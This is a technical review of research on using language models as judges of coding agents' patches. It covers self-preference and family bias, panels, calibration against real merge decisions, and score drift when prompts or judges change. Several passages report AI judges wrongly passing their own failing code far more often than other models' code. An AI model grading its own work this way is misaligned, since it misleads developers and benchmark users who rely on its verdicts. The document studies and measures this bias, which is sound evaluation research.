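A judge can look biased towards its own answers while underrating them. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each compared Qwen's answers to general questions with Llama's. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, less often than a panel of three other models did (54.5%). It would still look slightly biased if compared only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

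Measuring bias therefore requires an independent standard. Tests can provide one for correctness, and developers' labels can provide one for quality. Verdicts from other judges are a weaker substitute because those judges may make the same mistakes.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of its own patches and 65% of a rival's, a raw gap of 15 points. If 70% of its own patches and 60% of the rival's are correct, the judge overrates both, but its own by more:

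(80 − 70) − (65 − 60) = 5 points

Ten of the 15 points come from better code, and the other five might be self-preference. With 100 patches from each model, the 95% confidence interval for those five points would be about −2 to 12, assuming the judge's only errors were false accepts. About 300 patches from each would be enough to exclude zero.

The excess can also mislead, because a lenient judge has more chances to be wrong about a model with more bad patches. A judge that passed every correct patch and 30% of incorrect ones, whoever wrote them, would overrate its own patches by 9 points and the rival's by 12, so it would appear biased against its own. The builder should therefore compare false accept rates too. If the judge in the example made only false accepts, it passed 10 of every 30 bad patches of its own (33%) and 5 of every 40 from the rival (12.5%).

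Even equal error rates are hard to interpret if one model's mistakes are subtler. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, addresses this with control judges. It calculates how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the corresponding figure for six unrelated judges. If all the judges overrate a model, the cause is probably something in its outputs.

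### Results on code

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models write Java and Python functions and then judge whether each function was correct. The models also judged functions written by people. The bias coefficient is the average difference between the judge's verdict and the test result:

bias = (ΣJᵢ − ΣOᵢ) / n

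Here *Jᵢ* is 1 if the judge accepts function *i*, *Oᵢ* is 1 if the function passes its tests, and each is otherwise 0. A positive value means the judge accepts more functions than pass their tests. False accepts and false rejects can cancel out, so the value can be zero even if the judge is inaccurate.

These are the results for Java. The third column is a simple average calculated from the published coefficients for the other seven models.

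| Judge | Own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.59 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.47 |

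Four of the judges overrated their own code less than other models' code. GPT-4-turbo showed the largest gap in the other direction, overrating its own code by 15 points more than other models' code. Crupi and colleagues found this difference statistically significant but classed the effect as negligible on a standard scale, though 15 points would matter a great deal on a leaderboard. The six judges from other families serve as a control. On average, they overrated GPT-4-turbo's code by 0.43 and code from the six non-GPT models by 0.44, so GPT-4-turbo's code was not especially easy to overrate. This makes self-preference a more likely explanation.

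The coefficients for human code are negative partly because the researchers kept only problems where the human solution passed the tests, so a judge could underrate that code but not overrate it. Some of the difference still appears to be real. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human functions but only 28% of all functions that passed, so it must have rejected passing code by models less often. The researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a model, but the models' passing solutions may instead have tended to be for easier problems.

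All eight judges were weak, and even GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the failing Java functions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested newer judges on 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a code-generation benchmark. They turned each hidden unit test into a yes-or-no criterion and asked the judge whether the program met it. The correct answer came from running the test, so it did not depend on taste.

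Researchers measured self-preference by dividing the judge's false accept rate on its own code by its average false accept rate on code from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They calculated a second ratio for code from other models in the judge's family.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Other families' failures wrongly passed | Ratio for own code | Ratio for relatives' code |
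|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it also had by far the highest ratio. This could be partly because strong models make subtler mistakes, and the study found that better models' errors were harder to judge. But when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the other model's.

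The ratio is a poor guide to how much a score will change. If GPT-5 had wrongly passed its own failures only as often as it passed those of other families, it would have made about 120 fewer false accepts, or 2% of the tests. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives about 110, also 2%, even though its ratio is only 1.8, because it had more failures to misjudge than GPT-5 did. A difference of two percentage points may still be enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard.

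*CodeAlignBench* (2025) comes closer to measuring code quality, because its judge checks whether models followed instructions to make changes that developers prefer. The benchmark used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. On one set of JavaScript tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's code beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 8.6 points with Claude judging and 1.3 with GPT-5 judging. On the other three sets, Claude's code led by about 2 points with GPT-5 judging. With Claude judging, it led by 1.7 points on one set, tied on another and trailed by 1.7 on the third. Without human labels, this comparison can't show which judge was right, but it gives little sign that Claude consistently favoured its own code.

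None of these studies checked judges' scores for the design or readability of whole patches against maintainers' views. The evidence for self-preference in code therefore comes mostly from judgments of correctness, which a good evaluation would measure with tests instead.

### Results on other tasks

Research on general questions and summaries has gone further in separating self-preference from family preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models. Three people and the same nine models scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

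judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ × own + λ × relative

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "relative" is 1 if another model from its family did. Each is otherwise 0, so γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. In the researchers' illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and an unrelated model's answer 0.40.

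The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were often small, but a difference of 0.02 was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results held when the researchers controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models.

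The regression doesn't establish why a judge favours its own answers. If the judge rates a certain style higher than people do, and its own model writes in that style, γ will include the effect. Someone ranking agents would want to know about the advantage whatever its cause.

In general chat, Awuni and colleagues separated family preference from self-preference by using panels in which no judge graded its own answers. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from all four, making 9,312 judgments. The extra support that judges gave their own family over the others had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of that family's answers, so it is not a reliable measure of bias. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.4).

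The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, so the difference was 7.6 points for both families. All four judges supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by an average of 6.7 points, and controlling for human preferences didn't reduce the effect. A builder can make the same comparison by having several judges grade the same set of patches.

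*PRIMEAPE* also found positive self-preference for most pairs of related judges and models. On HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, relative to how it scored the other models. The reference was a vote of five other models, so the figure depends on those models being right.

### Familiar text, shared style and shared blind spots

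Judges may favour text that they find easy to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and these probabilities measure how familiar the text is to the model. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned the average token about twice the probability when an answer came from their own family rather than another. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the effect, because a judge might also find good answers more predictable. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference remained among the most predictable quarter of programs, with a ratio of 1.48 for nine open-weight judges. Familiarity is therefore unlikely to fully explain self-preference in code.

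A judge might also recognise its own style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which studied text rather than code, found that models better at recognising their own outputs also showed stronger self-preference. The LiveCodeBench results fit this pattern. The open-weight judges' ratio was 1.88 for programs they correctly identified as their own, and 0.72 for those they didn't.

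Changing the style is a more direct test. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' general-purpose answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Style seems to account for much of the bias in that case, but none of these studies includes an equivalent experiment on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stylistic similarity within a model family may cause favouritism in code judging, but they changed only the notes around the code.

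The third explanation is that a model that misunderstands a requirement when writing code may misunderstand it again when judging. It has already missed the errors in its own code once, whereas it might have avoided the errors in a rival's code. Such a judge would have a higher false accept rate on its own code than on a rival's, even if it had no preference for its own style.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports this explanation with experiments on mathematics, factual questions and code. Judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on tasks where they performed badly. Shared blind spots are probably a large part of the problem when judges assess correctness. They may matter less for readability, where a judge can prefer its family's habits without misunderstanding the code.

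### Choosing a judge from another family

The simplest remedy is to use a judge unrelated to any of the agents, but if a benchmark includes models from all the leading developers, there may be no strong unrelated judge left. If each agent has a different judge, some agents may be judged more strictly than others. Models from different families can also be related, because developers sometimes train a model on another company's outputs.

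Choosing the most capable judge doesn't avoid self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that self-preference in Qwen models fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion, but the smallest models could barely judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 mainstream models using pairs of answers with nearly equal scores, and found that more capable models were often no fairer. GPT-5's results on code are consistent with this.

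Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces a judge's self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it reduced harmful self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction when they increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they tested this only on instructions such as "no commas", and their estimates were imprecise.

### Using a mixed panel

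A panel takes a majority vote of judges from several model families, so no judge decides the result alone. On LiveCodeBench, a panel of five reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. The panel was still about four times as likely to wrongly pass failing code from GPT-5 as failing code from an unrelated model.

Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to including accurate judges. Their regression doesn't establish this, because it predicts the panel members' average self-preference when each judges alone, not the bias of their combined vote. On LiveCodeBench, average self-preference rose with accuracy.

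The panel's membership still affects the result. In the chat experiments by Awuni and colleagues, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. A builder can rerun the vote without the judges from each agent's model family and report any change in the ranking. Leaving out these judges is also important when the panel is the reference for measuring bias. On HealthBench, GPT-oss-120B showed no self-preference when measured against a panel that included it, but had a self-preference ratio of 1.26 once the researchers removed its family from the panel.

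Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the bias and subtracting it from the judge's scores where human labels are available. They recommend a mixed panel of judges when there are no labels. A correction estimated on chat answers shouldn't be applied to patches, because self-preference varied between tasks even within their data.

### Hiding the author and changing the style

Removing the model's name from the prompt takes almost no work, and the builder should also remove commit messages or comments that identify the agent. But the prompts Pombal and colleagues published didn't name the author, and their judges still showed self-preference. Hiding the author prevents a judge from reacting to a label, but the judge still sees the familiar code.

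Running every patch through the project's formatter can remove differences in layout. Having another model rewrite the code can remove more differences in style, but it might also repair a bug, add one, or remove the qualities that a readability judge is supposed to grade. It could also give every patch the style of the rewriting model's family. Rewriting is therefore safer as an experiment than as part of the scoring. The builder can confirm that the original and rewritten versions behave identically, grade both, and see whether the judge favours code from its own family less after the rewrite.

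Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on separate dimensions before giving a verdict. Their work didn't cover code. A rubric already divides the judgment in a similar way, and the LiveCodeBench results show that a large bias can remain even with precise, objective criteria.

### Why shared blind spots remain

Suppose a task requires a program to round halves up, so that 2.5 becomes 3, but an agent uses Python's built-in `round()`, which rounds 2.5 to 2. A judge that treats `round()` as rounding halves up will accept the patch. Hiding the agent's name, reformatting the code or renaming its variables won't prevent this mistake. A judge from another family may make the same mistake, because developers train their models on much of the same public code.

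A panel can't outvote an error that most of its members share. If five judges each miss 20% of faults independently, a majority will miss about 6%, but if they all miss the same faults, the panel will still miss 20%. Pombal and colleagues found evidence of shared errors among the largest judges from five families. They looked at 1,850 LiveCodeBench items where every model's program had failed the test, so the correct answer was always "fail". The judges still agreed more than chance would predict on which items to pass, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15.

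The bias measurement also leaves out these errors if other models supply the reference, because a fault that every model misses counts as good code. In the rounding example, a test with 2.5 as the input would reveal the mistake. To find design faults that tests can't detect, the builder needs a developer to review a random sample of patches that the whole panel approved, since a review of only the patches the judges disagreed on would exclude them.

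## Checking the judge against real merge decisions

Developers can review only a small sample of a judge's verdicts, but projects already record a decision on every pull request they close. Those decisions come from maintainers who had to live with the result, while METR's reviewers made hypothetical merge decisions. A team could run its judge on thousands of old pull requests, count each merge as an accept and each closure without a merge as a reject, and calculate kappa as usual. These labels are imperfect because people merge and close pull requests for many reasons unrelated to the code.

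Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses the public dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It covers 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories up to August 1, 2025. For 33,596 of them, from repositories with more than 100 stars, it also includes diffs, reviews and a timeline of events. A later version has 2.7 million pull requests, but these also date from 2025, so the agents are well behind those in use now.

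When coding agents are ranked by their merge rates in AIDev, much of the order depends on who is allowed to merge pull requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among closed pull requests in the smaller set, projects merged 85.8% of Codex's, 74.6% of Cursor's, 71.3% of Claude Code's, 55.5% of Devin's and 55.0% of Copilot's. The rate for human developers was 82.6%.

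### AutoRefine: calibrating a judge on outcomes

Researchers at Meta published a method in November 2026 that uses outcomes to improve a judge's prompt while trying to filter out the misleading ones. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, start with patches that carry a label from the company's workflow, such as whether the tests passed or whether engineers merged the change. The method then works like this:

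1. A "teacher" model reads everything the judge will see, plus the outcome. If it can explain the outcome from the patch, it writes the explanation down. If it can't, it abstains, and the patch leaves the training data.
2. The judge grades the remaining patches with its current prompt.
3. Wherever the judge and the label disagree, another model compares the judge's reasoning with the teacher's explanation and proposes edits to the prompt. Each new reason to fail a patch must come with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything.
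4. The loop runs up to five times, and a validation set that the teacher never filters decides which prompt to keep.

The researchers measure agreement with Scott's π, which is close to Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled verdicts.

In the first experiment, the labels came from hidden tests, which were reliable enough to use without the teacher. The judge compared an agent's patch with the change Meta had shipped. Calibration on 127 patches raised π from 0.36 to 0.60 on 85 held-out tasks. The calibrated judge caught 64% of the failing patches, up from 50%, and passed 95% of the working ones, up from 89%. Adjusting the uncalibrated judge's pass mark on the training data didn't produce these gains. Only 13 of the 85 patches failed, though, so the calibrated judge caught about two more failures and rejected about four fewer good patches.

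The researchers also tried hiding the shipped change from the judge and the teacher. Because the failing patches looked correct, the teacher then abstained on 12 of the 13 failures in the validation set. It abstained on none of the 72 passes. Two teams of engineers reviewed 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained, and one team called only two of them incorrect, while the other called only three. Changing the judge's prompt won't help when the patch doesn't reveal the fault.

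The second experiment used real merge decisions on patches from a Meta agent that proposes performance optimizations. The team already had a judge for this agent, tuned on an earlier version of its workflow. They recalibrated the judge on 125 newer patches, of which the teacher removed 19.

| Patches used for testing | π, old → new judge | Merged patches accepted | Abandoned patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
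| 17 current patches, not used in calibration | 0.16 → 0.51 | 6 → 8 of 8 | 4 → 5 of 9 |
| 43 current patches (those 17, plus 26 used to choose the prompt) | 0.07 → 0.38 | 12 → 18 of 20 | 11 → 12 of 23 |
| 16 older patches | 0.50 → −0.02 | 6 → 5 of 8 | 6 → 3 of 8 |

The rise from 0.16 to 0.51 is three more correct verdicts out of 17, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.00 to 0.74. Nearly all of the improvement on current patches came from accepting more of those engineers merged. That suits a filter that decides which patches reach reviewers, but in a benchmark this judge would inflate scores, as would the judge for Meta's test-repair agent. It accepted 29 of the 43 patches (67%), while engineers merged 20 (47%).

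The teacher is a mixed success too. It abstained on 60% of the patches that engineers abandoned after code review, 32% of abandoned drafts and 5.5% of merged patches. Reviewers' comments partly support these choices. Where a comment gave a reason for abandoning the patch, the reason was visible in the code for 13 of the 19 patches the teacher kept, but for only 14 of the 38 it abstained on. The others were duplicates, superseded work or stale patches that a bot had closed. Abstaining on those 14 was a loss, because a reviewer had found a visible fault that the teacher couldn't find, and a judge could have learned from it. The teacher and the judge both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they probably overlook many of the same things.

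The filter is also better at catching merged patches mislabelled as abandoned than the reverse. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the teacher reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. It removed 13 of the 24 merged patches mislabelled as abandoned, but only 3 of the 22 abandoned patches mislabelled as merged. Bad code that someone merged would therefore mostly stay in the training data as an example of good code.

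All of this evidence comes from one company, with one calibration run per setting and one agent in the merge experiment. In that experiment, most of the abandoned patches never reached code review because the team running the agent discarded them as drafts.

### Why projects close agents' pull requests

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, describes two pull requests that deleted the same two lines of duplicated output in crewAI, an open-source framework for building agents. The coding agent Devin opened the first in the first half of 2025. A maintainer's account posted an automated review, but nobody approved the pull request, and eight days later Devin closed it for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a developer opened the second. Another contributor approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it. A judge that reads only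 the diff should give both pull requests the same verdict, so it will disagree with one of the two merge decisions.

Cases like this are common. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, began with 11,048 closed pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars, and removed 1,249 that had no human comments. They then read the discussion, test results and commits for 353 rejected and 364 merged ones. Two annotators coded each case, with a kappa of about 0.90 on the rejections:

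- In 35.7% of rejections, the agent had clearly failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer found that the change didn't work.
- In 31.2%, the cause was the workflow, such as a duplicate, a newer replacement, inactivity or a pull request opened only as a test.
- The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

Some of the unexplained rejections must have been for bad code, so 35.7% is a minimum. Among rejections with a visible reason, the agent had failed in 53%.

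Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 67.9% of 654 rejected agent pull requests. Including pull requests without human comments probably raised that share. Human developers' rejected pull requests were almost as likely to lack an explanation (62.4%), so the problem isn't specific to agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 23% of 600 rejected pull requests were duplicates and 22% had problems in the code itself. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that maintainers had turned down only 4.9% of 326 unmerged fixes after review and revision. Some closed pull requests never contained a finished patch. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to problems on the agent provider's side, including one where Copilot reached its rate limit.

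The mix of rejection reasons also varies by agent. Peralta and colleagues attributed 45% of Devin's rejections to the workflow but only 17% of Codex's, partly because Devin closes its own inactive pull requests. If a team calculated each agent's false accept rate from raw merge labels, a fair judge would appear too lenient towards Devin.

### How wrong labels hide a good judge

Suppose a team tests a judge on 100 merged and 100 rejected pull requests. All the merged code is good. Of the rejected pull requests, 40 contain bad code, and 60 contain good code that the project closed for some other reason. The judge is right about the code 90% of the time:

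| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, good code (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Rejected, bad code (40) | 4 | 36 |
| Rejected, good code (60) | 54 | 6 |

The judge is right about the quality of 180 of the 200 patches, but it agrees with only 132 of the merge labels (90 + 36 + 6), or 66%. When it is measured against merge labels instead of code quality, its kappa drops from 0.72 to 0.32 and its false accept rate rises from 10% to 58%. Even a judge that assessed code quality perfectly would agree with only 70% of the labels.

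Wrong labels also make judges harder to tell apart. A second judge that assessed 80% of the code correctly would agree with 62% of the labels, so a ten-point difference in accuracy between the judges shrinks to a four-point difference in agreement with the labels.

If the team removes 30 of the 60 mislabelled rejections but leaves the other 30 because nobody explained them, the first judge's apparent accuracy rises only to 76%.

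### What a merge shows

The calculation assumes that all merged code is good, which is also doubtful. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that submitters had merged 77.51% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.63% of human developers'. In most of these agent cases, the submitter is a person using an agent. Qi and colleagues explain that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from their user's account. In their sample, those users made 81% to 95% of the merges. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to merge their work. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, whose users can merge for them, have the three highest merge rates in AIDev.

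The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, self-merged a Codex fix four minutes after it was opened, with no review or comment. The fix was meant to store the results of a calculation so that zooming wouldn't repeat it. But the code checked a stored value that it never set, so the calculation still ran on every zoom for audio the library had decoded itself.

Other people rarely review agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's smaller set had no review at all and that most of the rest had reviews only from AI agents, which leaves about 16% reviewed by a person. Even human comments may not assess the code, since 28% of those on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check.

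When reviewers do get involved, they often improve the patch before merging it. Peralta and colleagues found such improvements in 15.4% of the merged pull requests they inspected. In half of those cases the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits, commonly to supply missing tests or follow the project's conventions. A rubric is supposed to grade these qualities, so a judge that reads the final version may give the agent credit for the reviewer's work. Reviewers had helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests in the sample, but only 1 of Codex's 167.

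Qi and colleagues also reran 30 merged performance fixes. Eighteen delivered an improvement that met the study's standard, three fell short of the speed-up they claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. The researchers chose fixes that were practical to rebuild and measure, so these shares may not hold for merged fixes in general.

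Later repairs are another sign that a merged patch had a fault. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed an agent's change within 30 days of its merge. They confirmed such a fix for 4.5% of 4,505 merged pull requests. The odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes merged in the same repositories over the same period (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The method misses slower fixes and fixes made in other files, so the true rates are higher. A team could remove merged patches that soon needed repair from its labelled data, but this would correct few labels, and it would miss clumsy designs that work, which nobody may ever fix.

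### Predicting merges without judging the code

A judge can agree with merge decisions without recognising good code. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict merges from information available when a pull request opens, such as the length of its title and description, the number of lines changed and the repository's popularity. None of their models analysed what the code did. The best had an F1 score of 0.958, but always predicting a merge scored 0.957 because projects had merged almost 92% of the pull requests.

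The model's ROC-AUC was 0.676, where 0.5 is chance. The length of the description and title were among its strongest predictors, so a judge that scores similarly against raw merge labels may not be measuring quality at all. Yoshioka and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.960 for agents' pull requests, but their model's inputs also included information about the review and whether the submitter had merged the change, which a judge wouldn't have.

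A repository's past merge decisions are especially useful for predicting new ones. In Qi and colleagues' study, projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. The type of problem, the presence of tests and the attached measurements didn't reliably distinguish merged fixes from rejected ones.

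Pooling the agents can also create false patterns. Rejected fixes had much longer descriptions than merged ones, with medians of 271 and 97 words, but this difference disappeared within Copilot, Codex and Devin. It appeared in the pooled data because agents write descriptions differently, and Codex, whose users merge most of its work, writes short ones. A judge that scored down long descriptions would look accurate on the pooled data, even though length doesn't distinguish merged from rejected fixes within any of these three agents.

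### Making the labels usable

A team that wants to use merge decisions should first look at who made them. The simplest rule is to drop unreviewed merges and any self-merge that another person didn't approve first. The developer in the crewAI example merged his own pull request, but only after a contributor had approved it, so that label is usable. Account names aren't enough to apply the rule. In crewAI, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had an automated review posted from a maintainer's account. A merge of a bot's pull request is also effectively a self-merge if the person who merged it had asked the bot for the change.

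The next step is to sort the rejections by reading their discussions, without seeing the judge's verdicts. A pull request closed over an objection to its code counts as a reject. The main test set excludes workflow closures and unexplained closures. If tests run before the judge, the set should also exclude rejections caused only by a failing check. Nakashima and colleagues tested shortcuts for finding unexplained closures, such as flagging any pull request that its author closed within seven days. The best combination had an F1 score of 69%, averaged over explained and unexplained closures, which is good enough for a first pass but not for final labels.

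Sorting may leave rejects that are easier than average, because reviewers may be more likely to explain a rejection when the fault is obvious. Developers can check by labeling a random sample of the unexplained rejections. A filter like AutoRefine's teacher is suitable only for training data, because removing every test case that a model can't explain would hide the judge's mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues left their validation and test sets unfiltered for the merge experiment.

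The judge should grade the patch as the agent first submitted it. If a reviewer asked for changes before merging, the first version wasn't mergeable by the usual definition, so its label should be "reject" even though the pull request was later merged. The final version can be a separate "accept" example, but it shouldn't count towards the agent's score if a reviewer wrote part of it.

Comparisons should stay within a repository, and preferably within one agent, so that the judge can't do well just by recognising projects that merge almost everything. In a small test, Qi and colleagues gave a Claude Opus judge 40 pairs of performance fixes, one merged and one rejected, by the same agent in the same repository, and asked which it would merge. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs (82.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 91%). Always choosing the smaller fix would have been right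 in 23 pairs. The judge's responses often included the objection that the rejected fix added caches, options or helper modules that the problem didn't require.

This is the most encouraging result for model judges on real merge decisions, and it contrasts sharply with Mathlib, where Xie and colleagues found that models rarely recognised contributions that weren't ready to merge. But the judge may have seen the final version of the merged fixes, after reviewers had improved them. It may also have memorised the outcomes, since the pull requests were public. Suitable pairs are also scarce. Only 74 of the 502 repositories with closed fixes had both a merged and a rejected one.

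Splitting the data by date deals with the memory problem if every test case is newer than the judge's training data. AIDev is too old to test late-2026 models this way, so a team would have to collect recent pull requests itself. It should calibrate the judge on the earlier decisions in that data and test it on the later ones, because a random split would hide the kind of drift Meta saw when its agent's workflow changed. The test labels should also come from decisions people made without seeing the judge's verdict. Otherwise a maintainer who trusts the judge may reject whatever it rejects, and the judge's measured agreement will rise even if its judgement hasn't improved.

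## Keeping scores comparable when the judge or prompt changes

When a team validates a judge, the result applies only to the model, prompt and rubric it tested. Few benchmarks keep all three for long, because developers retire models, and teams improve their prompts and replace tasks that have become too easy. If an agent scores 60% in spring and its successor scores 63% in autumn, the extra three points could come from better patches or from a more lenient judge.

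### How much each change can move a score

The score for the same patches can change if the team grades them again, rewords the prompt, replaces the judge or revises the rubric. A different set of tasks can also change it. This table gives one measurement of each effect. The percentages in the middle three rows are simple calculations from the published results.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect | Study |
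|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the judge graded again) | Patches, criteria and judge | 2 of 100 criteria got mixed verdicts over five gradings | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Prompt also asked for an explanation | GPT-4o and the HumanEval programs | Programs accepted fell from 38% to 21% | Jin and Chen |
| Judge, from GPT-4o to Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt and Python programs | Programs accepted fell from 61% to 33% | Moon and colleagues |
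| Rubric, before and after developers edited it | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 115 patches at Google | Patches accepted rose from 42% to 55% | Shi and colleagues |
| Tasks, from all 150 to the hardest 100 | Claude Opus 4.8 and FrontierCode 1.0's grading | Score fell from 51.8% to 34.3% | Cognition |

The studies used different code and judges, so the order of these effects may not hold elsewhere.

#### Grading the same patches again

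Raghavendra and colleagues took five criteria from each of 20 tasks and had GPT-5 grade each criterion five times. GPT-5 gave mixed verdicts on 2 of the 100 criteria when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics and on 9 when the much weaker Qwen3-32B did. The researchers attribute the consistency to their instruction that each criterion should check one thing and make sense by itself.

Verdicts on pairs of answers were less repeatable in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, especially on hard items. Their Qwen3-4B judge gave the same verdict twice on 92% of easy code-generation pairs but only 77% of hard ones. The same judge may therefore give noisier verdicts when a benchmark moves to harder tasks.

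Random reversals mostly cancel out in an average. If a share *D* of verdicts changes between two gradings of the same *n* patches, and the changes have no preferred direction, the difference between the two acceptance rates has a standard deviation of:

√(*D* / *n*)

For 500 patches, this is 1.8 percentage points if 16% of verdicts change and 0.4 if 1% do. The other changes in the table are more worrying because they shift many verdicts in the same direction, which grading more patches doesn't correct.

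#### Rewording the prompt

When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its verdict, the share of programs it accepted fell by almost half, although the code was identical. The same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate only from 38% to 34%. Because the effect differs between models, a team has to measure it on its own judge.

Editing a judge's prompt can change which answers it favors while barely affecting its accuracy. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, adding a note that called the first answer "refined" changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy on code generation only from 71.5% to 71.1%, averaged over both orders. But the first answer won 56% of comparisons with the note, up from 46% without it. Most prompt edits are more neutral than that note, but the team should still compare acceptance rates and win rates before and after an edit, as well as accuracy.

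#### Replacing the judge

*Agentic Rubrics* reports similar results across judges when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics and Qwen3-Coder wrote the patches. The result was 52.6% with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and 54.2%, 54.3% and 55.0% with GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each figure has a margin of about ±2.2 points, so the differences could be small or nonexistent.

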